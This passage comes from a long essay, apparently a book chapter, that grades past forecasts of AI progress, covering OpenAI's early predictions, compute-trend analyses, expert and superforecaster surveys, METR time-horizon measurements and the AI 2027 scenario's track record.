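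Sutskever's recollection also differs from the written record on the order of events. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reported his trial testimony that discussion of a for-profit company began in August 2017, when OpenAI's program beat a leading player at the video game Dota 2. He told jurors that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer". The emails and messages show that a month before that match, he had already made the hardware argument, and Brockman and Musk had discussed a for-profit structure.

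### How Sutskever's dated predictions turned out

Sutskever's emails from the summer of 2017 are valuable because they contain several predictions with deadlines. Taking all the ones that can be checked, instead of the most impressive, gives this record:

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's program masters one-on-one Dota 2 | July 2017 | Done in August 2017 |
| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | August 2017 | Still unsolved in 2022 |
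| A physical robot hand solves a Rubik's cube | September 2017 | Altman still listed the demonstration as a plan in December 2018 |
| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | No |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Years late |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | Years late |
| There are convincing chatbots, though none passes for human in a strict test | July 2020 | Close: GPT-3 became available in June 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 |

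Most of these predictions were too early, some by a wide margin. But a sceptic in 2017 who thought that computers would never do such things, or not for fifty years, would have been more wrong about the theorem, the programming competitions and the chatbots. Clark found that OpenAI, in its announcement of GPT-2, was also right about the direction of progress but wrong about the date.

OpenAI's leaders expected progress to come from self-play, in which a program improves by competing against copies of itself, as OpenAI's Dota program did. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that this was the credible path. That April, Musk received an email passing on Altman's report that the Dota program's rapid improvement was making some people at OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. The methods that worked in games did not carry over well to other tasks, and ChatGPT came from language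 models instead.

OpenAI was also working on language. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018), Brockman described its early language model, which had learned from thousands of books, and expected the approach to lead to a system that could read the internet. In December 2018, Altman hoped OpenAI would be able to generate short stories and build a good dialogue program the following year. But he listed these after Dota and the robot hand, two months before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

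### Well-placed doubters

Many of the people who doubted OpenAI had good information. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) describes messages from August 2017 to January 2018 in which senior Microsoft executives considered giving OpenAI more cheap computing and doubted that it was near a breakthrough. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, recalled at the trial that most people there had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims, and the emails from the time support his recollection.

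Scott had been a sceptic too. In a 2019 email to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates, he admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of rivals' work on large language systems, called that a mistake, and said Microsoft was several years behind (quoted in Andrews, 2026, *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)*). He had changed his mind after Microsoft tried and failed to reproduce the work. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year. Nadella later recalled Gates predicting that the company would "burn" the money.

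Musk's doubts were about money. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of mattering, compared with Google and DeepMind, at "0%" unless its resources and execution changed dramatically. He accepted that very large computers would produce powerful AI, so he thought a small non-profit had no hope.

Some doubts about scaling remained after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 essay by a scaling enthusiast outside the laboratories, says most researchers called the paper disappointing because such a large increase in size had brought only moderate gains on benchmarks. Opinion changed over the next six months as people used the model and saw what it wrote.

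The people who later founded Anthropic were less certain at the time than their reputation suggests. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that when several of them worked out scaling laws at OpenAI in 2019, they thought logical reasoning, long-term memory or handling images alongside text might stop progress. This account is a recollection, but it is believable because it does not flatter them.

### What the growth in compute implied

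People who expected rapid AI progress and people who doubted it often started from the same evidence. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the compute behind well-known AI results and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. The total increase was more than 300,000-fold, compared with sevenfold at the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every two years. The growth came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

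Amodei and Hernandez accepted that cost would eventually slow the growth in compute, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. They concluded that people should start work immediately on safety and malicious uses. A month earlier, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later another founder of Anthropic, had made measuring and forecasting AI a main subject of his testimony to Congress (Clark 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). In June, Brockman told Congress that OpenAI expected the trend to continue and thought compute could grow substantially each year for at least five more years (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). He did not know whether that would be enough for AGI, and warned against being too confident either way.

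Carey (2018) concluded in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the growth in computing power used for the largest AI training runs would soon become too expensive to sustain. Carey estimated that the largest run so far, for DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million. The cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, 2,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, so companies could sustain the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government could sustain it for five or six years if it spent about 1 per cent of national output, as the United States did on the atomic bomb at the project's peak. Much cheaper specialised chips could add three or four years to either figure.

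On the other hand, a few more years of the trend would take AI a very long way. Carey calculated how much compute it would take to simulate a human brain for the eighteen years of a childhood. The median published estimate for simulating a brain is 10¹⁸ calculations per second, which gives

10¹⁸ × 86,400 × 365 × 18 ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁶ calculations

or about 7 million petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero had used 1,860. The trend would cover the difference in about 3.5 years, just as companies ran out of money. Someone who thought that AGI needed about that much compute could expect it by 2022. Someone who thought that it needed much more could expect AI research to stall at about the same time. The published estimates gave little help in choosing between these views, since the lowest was 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, and the highest was 7 × 10¹³.

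The trend stopped almost immediately. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found in 2021 that the compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled in three years, when the trend implied about ten doublings. GPT-3's training compute was about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, roughly twice AlphaGo Zero's.

People who predicted that the trend would end soon were therefore right, but those who inferred that progress would slow down were wrong. The graph tracked the largest run of any kind. DeepMind had used its compute for the game of Go. OpenAI then used a similar amount for predicting text, so language models grew more than a hundredfold in a little over a year while the overall record barely moved. Both of Carey's readings used compute as the main measure of progress, so they left out how much more useful a given amount of compute could become.

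### Did insiders know more than outsiders?

There is a reasonable case that people inside the laboratories knew more than outsiders about the progress to come. A laboratory can use its models before anyone else. Andrews notes that outside experts were testing GPT-4 for OpenAI in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out and seven months before the public could use GPT-4. OpenAI's researchers also had their scaling curves before they published them. And people who build large models learn things that are hard to get from a paper, as Scott discovered when Microsoft failed to copy its rivals.

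Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, argue that insiders have little advantage in predicting AI progress. They were writing at the end of 2024, when several industry leaders had suddenly stopped predicting that larger models would keep bringing progress. They estimate that private information puts insiders a few months ahead at most, a small part of a three-year forecast, because many companies are close to the leading edge and some publish their weights and methods. They see as much technical expertise in universities as in companies, and don't think extending a trend line requires much of it. They think business and social questions matter at least as much, and that engineers tend to neglect them. They also point out that when insiders finally went public with warnings about safety, they relied mostly on the same speculation as everyone else.

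Their other objection is that insiders benefit from the predictions they make. Sutskever had a reason to promote scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and to play it down after he founded a smaller company that could not afford as much compute. Insiders who work among colleagues with the same hopes may also come to believe their own publicity.

Private documents allow a partial test of whether OpenAI's leaders were exaggerating in public to attract money. If they were, they should have been more cautious in private, but they were not. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years, which was far bolder than the testimony to Congress five months later. Musk was a donor, and these emails were partly requests for money, which weakens them as evidence of sincerity. But Brockman was not asking anyone for money in his journal,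 where he hypothesized in November 2017 that the robot hand and the full five-a-side version of Dota would leave OpenAI in a "totally diff world". That entry fits sincere overconfidence, which groupthink could produce, better than salesmanship.

Private evidence could also mislead. The Dota results that alarmed people inside OpenAI in 2018 were real but a poor guide to where the next advances would come from. Brockman expected compute to keep growing at the same rate just as the growth was stopping, although OpenAI was one of the few organisations deciding how much to spend. By contrast, much of the evidence for scaling was public. Hestness and colleagues had published their power laws in 2017, and *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* was written by someone who became a firm believer in scaling from outside the industry. According to that essay, nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular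 ChatGPT would be.

How much to defer to insiders therefore depends on what they are predicting. A lead of a few months does little to help forecast the date of AGI. But a company deciding whether to release a model can test it, while outsiders can judge only from its predecessors, so the developer has a real advantage in knowing what that model can do. The record before ChatGPT gives little reason to trust insiders over well-read outsiders on how the public will use a model or what the field will look like in five years.

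### The predictions people remember

Histories of this period can easily make insiders look like better forecasters than they were. Andrews tells the story mostly through people who turned out to be right about scaling. Their evidence that scaling worked was a formula fitted to experiments, not the "mathematical proof" Andrews says they had, and the compute allocation it implied needed correcting two years later. Andrews also cites Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who in 2011 gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028. That date has not arrived, so nobody can yet count the forecast as a success.

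Selective quotation can make past predictions look more accurate than they were. Suppose that in 2018 a hundred prominent people made confident predictions about chatbots, and twenty of them said that millions of people would be using one within five years. Writers looking back would quote those twenty and hardly mention the eighty who were wrong, so readers would see a perfect record. Now suppose that each of the twenty had also made four other equally confident predictions, and that a quarter of those came true. In total, 40 of their 100 predictions would have been correct.

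People also quote selectively from within a single document. Karpathy's email of January 2018 is now quoted for its remark about compute, but in it he also suggested that Tesla, with OpenAI's help, could have a working system for full self-driving in about two to three years. People's recollections are selective too. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported Brockman's testimony that Musk had once belittled a researcher so badly that the person nearly left the field. The story was worth telling in court because the researcher later became a key figure behind ChatGPT. A similar story about a researcher whose projects failed probably would not have come up.

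Narayanan and colleagues suggest a systematic study of every prediction about AI that prominent insiders made over ten years. A fair study would have to choose people by the positions they held at the start, so that it included the heads of laboratories that failed as well as those that became famous. It would collect all their dated predictions, including private ones where possible, and have someone who did not know who had made them judge whether each came true. It would also need outsiders who answered the same questions at the same time, because a score of 40 per cent could be good or bad depending on how hard the questions were.

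Many statements would still be impossible to score. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI could persuade reputable people that AGI "can really happen" within ten years, but this was a claim about persuasion, and he gave no probability. Musk's estimate of 0 per cent applied only if OpenAI's resources and execution did not change dramatically. Microsoft invested its $1 billion the following year, so OpenAI's later success does not show that Musk was wrong.

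## How accurate have forecasts one to three years ahead been?

Since 2021, researchers have run contests and surveys that collect AI predictions with numbers and dates, so anyone can check them later. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, but some median forecasts were very close and a few well-known forecasts were overestimates.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy for forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It equals (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave the event, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 30 per cent chance scores 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

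The rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who really believes the chance is 30 per cent, and says so, can expect to score

0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21

Saying 10 per cent or 50 per cent instead would raise the expected score to 0.25. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Another is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to what happened. This is also the formula for a language model's loss on a word, and it penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the first rule does.

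One event proves little about a forecaster's accuracy, since things with a 2 per cent chance should happen one time in fifty. With many forecasts, we can check whether they are calibrated, meaning that events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. For quantities such as benchmark scores, forecasters usually give a median and a range. If they are well calibrated, about 80 per cent of their 80 per cent ranges will contain the true value.

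### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI would have on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had written, and MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test on which DeepMind's Gopher scored 60 per cent.

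Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9 per cent. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7 per cent by June 2022, but it reached 50.3. On MMLU they expected 57.1 per cent, and the result was about 68. Both results were far in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on recognising actions in videos, and somewhat slower on resisting images altered to fool a model.

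The MATH result came from Google's Minerva model, which Google announced on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had announced it a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7 per cent, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. They would still have been wrong by the following summer, when the score reached 69.6 per cent. But when progress comes in jumps, how accurate a forecast looks can depend heavily on the deadline.

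Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made the forecasters look more overconfident than they were. The limit can't explain the whole error, because Steinhardt also paid for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which worked without it. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be above 50.3 per cent, a score AI had already reached in 2022.

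Some forecasters did better the next year. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranked the public forecasting site Metaculus about level with Steinhardt, followed by AI experts, then superforecasters, then Hypermind. Steinhardt had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU, but both results were well inside the predicted ranges. Steinhardt had earlier guessed that AI researchers would do worse than professional forecasters, and suggested that they improved because they now had to write down numbers instead of giving offhand opinions. The ranking covers only two benchmarks, and the experts and superforecasters had made forecasts for 2024, so Steinhardt had to judge them against Metaculus's later predictions.

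Those two groups came from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, held in 2022 for 169 people. Some were experts on particular threats to humanity, and others were superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what later happened in AI:

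| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did badly on the olympiad question, and the superforecasters did worse, with a logarithmic score of 3.8 against the experts' 2.5. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about one chance in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about one in 500. But the same general improvement in language models led to all four, so it is fairer to say that the superforecasters made one large mistake that affected four answers.

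Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved, which covered energy, weapons and disease as well as AI. As individuals, neither group beat two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Forecasters who expect little change do well on such questions but badly on AI benchmarks. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, since both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did.

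### The 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, the online publication AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such progress, helped analyse their answers. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which sharply raised two of the starting scores.

| Question | Level when people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
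|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
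| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |
| OpenAI raises its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Medium | 30% chance of high | High |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating | Low | 60% chance of medium | Medium |
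| OpenAI raises its rating of the risk from models acting on their own | Low | 65% chance of medium | Medium |

The FrontierMath median was very close to the final score, partly by luck. People who answered before o3 gave a median about 30 per cent too low, those who answered afterwards gave one about 10 per cent too high, and the two errors partly cancelled out. In May 2025, an Epoch AI researcher also thought 75 per cent was a reasonable forecast, having given too much weight to the jump that o3 made.

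The survey also asked for 80 per cent ranges, but fewer than half the participants gave them. These ranges contained the right answer 87 per cent of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70 per cent for Cybench and only 58 per cent for revenue. Across all the questions with ranges, the figure was roughly three-quarters, which is fairly good calibration. However, one unexpected result can make many participants' ranges wrong at once, so hundreds of ranges give much less evidence than hundreds of independent forecasts would.

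Participants underestimated revenue by the largest proportion. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. But even with the corrected figure, the doubling or tripling that many participants expected would have brought revenue to $19.2 billion at most, and it grew nearly fivefold.

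Forecasters did worst on the benchmark and the risk rating that bear most directly on whether a release is safe. Their forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, and they gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its chemical and biological risk rating, which it did. For the rating to rise, a model had to help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many participants thought both were unlikely. They were wrong about the second, but as far as Epoch AI knew, the first had not happened. On both questions, some participants had expected companies to avoid reporting bad news, so their forecasts depended on how candid they thought companies would be as well as on what they thought models could do.

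On the three risk ratings together, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

Someone who answered 50 per cent to every question would have scored 0.25. The results don't show that the forecasters had any skill, though three questions are too few to rule it out.

### METR's time horizons

Most benchmarks stop being useful once models approach full marks. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tries to avoid this by measuring the length of task a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

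*P*(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50 per cent time horizon. Its 80 per cent horizon is shorter. If *k* is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours has an 80 per cent horizon of one hour. These are human working times, and models usually finish much faster.

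The horizon has grown exponentially, but the rate depends on where the trend starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times. Starting from a horizon of five hours in January 2026, about the level of the best model METR had then measured, they lead to very different forecasts:

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
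| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 34 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 86 hours |

Forecasters who extend a trend must therefore also choose how much history to use. A trend based on a longer history is less affected by chance but slower to reflect a real change in pace.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year and forecast a median horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Less than two months later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra conceded that this was much too low and raised the forecast to more than 100 hours by December. In February METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, a figure it lowered to about 12 in March after fixing an error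 in its calculations.

That estimate of 12 hours was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to test the best models, and had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed either of Cotra's figures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evidence in November, and its title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

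ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models covered most of the 3-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, which may have made part of the recent trend look steeper than the underlying progress.

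Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt had found arguments for very fast progress fairly compelling, and such progress might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on compute. The forecast period has a year left.

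### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, asking each group the same questions. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14 per cent in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

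The apparent five-year error comes from a test of only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that earlier models had between them solved three, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts had forecast 14 per cent, or about two problems, which was too low by only a few problems.

The panel's forecasts of METR's 80 per cent horizon are easier to interpret. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

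The experts' figure implies a horizon that doubles about every seven months, METR's rate since 2019. The rate since 2024 would have given a horizon of about 11 hours. Forecasting the best model's score also partly means forecasting the scores of models that already exist. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened, but METR had not yet published its result, so the panel had to forecast without it.

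In that survey, superforecasters expected a model to reach an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours by 2028, earlier than experts, who said 2030, and the public, who said 2037.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who took part in LEAP, compared several groups' forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and that those who had been too optimistic were mainly leaders of AI companies. In August 2025, Todd had forecast a best score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by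 the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

The largest surprise was in research mathematics. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance that by December 2027 AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a $1 million prize for each. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer very hard questions with known answers and its ability to find something new. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had reported a median expert forecast of a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

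Todd blames two mistakes for forecasts that underestimated the speed of progress. One was assuming a rate of progress about halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. The other was expecting benchmark scores to rise by a fixed number of points. When a low score is growing exponentially, it takes as long to go from 10 to 20 per cent as from 2 to 4, so a forecast that it will rise only two points from 10 in the same time will be far too low.

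Todd's rule is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, is harsher. It marks only one of five settled predictions by prominent people as correct, the one about an olympiad gold medal. The misses include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

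Both assessments can be right. The website marks a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, just like one that never comes true, and it collects "the loudest" forecasts, which are likely to include the most extreme. Todd's rule allows for delay, but something predicted to take six months that takes 18 has still taken three times as long. Being a year early might matter much less to someone planning when to have safeguards ready than to an investor.

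### Grading AI 2027

The best-known forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over AI research and leading to superintelligence during 2027, and includes many numbers that can be checked before then. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both helped write the scenario, compared these numbers with what had happened. They concluded in February that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and in an update put it at about 75 per cent as of July.

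At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an event it places 21 months after publication would happen after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65). The events it places in 2027 would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, they would run from about August 2027 to December 2028.

The averages combine very different results:

- **SWE-bench Verified:** The scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5.
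- **OpenAI's revenue:** About $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- **Company valuation:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario had a leading company reach that figure.
- **METR's 80 per cent horizon:** 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's forecasting model, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve it originally published, which contained an error.

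The overall grade also depends on how the graders combine these results. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction and got between 58 and 66 per cent. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75 and a median of 84 per cent, but they considered that method worse.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's findings in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as in the past, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4 per cent chance under the most aggressive version of their own model.

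If the estimate is right, AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, but slower progress on the one that matters most to its story. The estimate is much less certain than a benchmark score, though. METR thought the total speed-up, including causes other than AI, could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

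### How far to trust the scores

Assessing forecasts before their deadlines makes forecasters look more prone to underestimate progress than they were. Suppose one person predicts a benchmark score of 30 per cent by the end of 2026 and another predicts 90, and by October the score is 50. The first forecast is already too low, but the second could still prove right, so a review written in October would count one underestimate and no overestimates. Todd's comparison and the early LEAP results include several forecasts that had not reached their deadlines. This bias can't explain a FrontierMath score of 94 per cent, but it will inflate any count of forecasts that were too low.

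People choose whether to answer such surveys, and AI Digest found its participants mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that this would have extremely bad results. Their accuracy on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well AI researchers in general would have done. But even this group underestimated revenue by almost half. Epoch AI found no difference beyond chance in accuracy on the research benchmarks between those who expected such machines by 2030 and the rest.

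Steinhardt, Todd, Cotra and the AI 2027 team all marked their own forecasts. Publishing their errors counts in their favour, but many of them think powerful AI is coming soon, and finding that progress was faster than expected supports that view. Cotra's second review, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), shows how much judgement the marking can involve. It covers ten tasks, five of which Cotra had thought AI was 80 per cent likely to do by the end of the year and five 20 per cent likely. By mid-August AI had clearly done two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest olympiad problem. It had probably made a simple commercial-quality game, but nobody had seen it organise a wedding, which was another of the tasks. Cotra counted a publishable mathematics paper as done "in spirit", since AI had proved the theorems but might not have been able to write them up.

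Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than predicted. But the original probabilities imply that about five of the ten milestones would be reached by December, and between two and four had been reached four and a half months before that deadline. That total is compatible with good calibration, even though progress in mathematics came much sooner than Cotra expected.

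Forecasting questions are also mostly about things that are easy to score, which are the things AI developers can most easily train models to do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models kept improving exponentially on some of METR's tasks, but METR's staff judged none of the AI tests that models designed for them to be useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 and 41 times longer than those the two companies observed, and AI 2027's were more than 100 times longer.

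Naam's comparison is a strong objection to using benchmark forecasts to predict when AI will do a researcher's whole job. It is weaker for tasks like finding a flaw in software, where a program can check whether an attack worked and the model can try again. In that respect hacking is more like a benchmark than like most office work, and the 2025 forecasters underestimated the models most on Cybench.

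## Why do forecasts go wrong over longer periods?

A forecaster who is slightly wrong about the speed of AI progress can look accurate after one year and be wildly wrong after five. Suppose two people agree on how long a task today's models can complete. One expects that length to double every seven months, and the other expects it to double every four. This is a realistic disagreement, since METR's own doubling times differ by even more. After *t* months, something that doubles every *d* months has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d*:

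| Months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 2.4 |
| 24 | 11-fold | 64-fold | 5.9 |
| 36 | 35-fold | 512-fold | 14.5 |
| 60 | 380-fold | 32,768-fold | 86 |

After one year, the difference is hard to detect. Starting from one-hour tasks, the two people would predict tasks of 3.3 and 8 hours, a smaller gap than METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6. After five years, one predicts a model that can do tasks that take about nine working weeks, and the other predicts 16 working years.

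The same error looks much smaller as a date. If progress follows the faster path, it reaches the 380-fold level after

60 × 4 ÷ 7 ≈ 34 months

so the person who expected the slower path was 86-fold too low about the level at five years, but only 26 months out about when AI would reach 380-fold. If progress follows the slower path, the person who expected 32,768-fold growth in 60 months has to wait 105. A developer who asks when models will be able to do some particular thing can therefore get a tolerable answer from a forecaster who has little idea what models will be like in five years.

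### When the pace itself changes

Both of these people assume a constant rate of growth, which is generous to them because new training methods can change the rate. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguished "grind" from "insight". People can estimate fairly well how long a known kind of work will take, such as finishing a video game, but they can't predict when someone will have a new idea. Scaling laws turned part of AI progress into grind, because developers could lower the loss by using more compute. Nobody could have used the 2020 curves to predict the later gains from reinforcement learning.

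Progress also depends on investment. If half of the growth in an ability comes from rising spending and half from better methods, an ability that doubles every four months will double only every eight months once spending levels off.

The largest uncertainty is how much AI will speed up AI research. Suppose a measure of capability first doubles in seven months, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. After a year, the measure is only about 6 per cent higher than it would be with a steady seven-month doubling. After five years it has doubled about 18 times, compared with eight or nine, and is nearly 1,000 times higher. Mathematically, it becomes infinite after 70 months, so something has to slow the growth before then, and forecasters must guess what and when. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues,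 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes a model of this feedback by the researcher Tom Davidson. The model predicts either a gradual transition or a few years of very rapid gains, depending largely on how quickly AI is assumed to take over research work.

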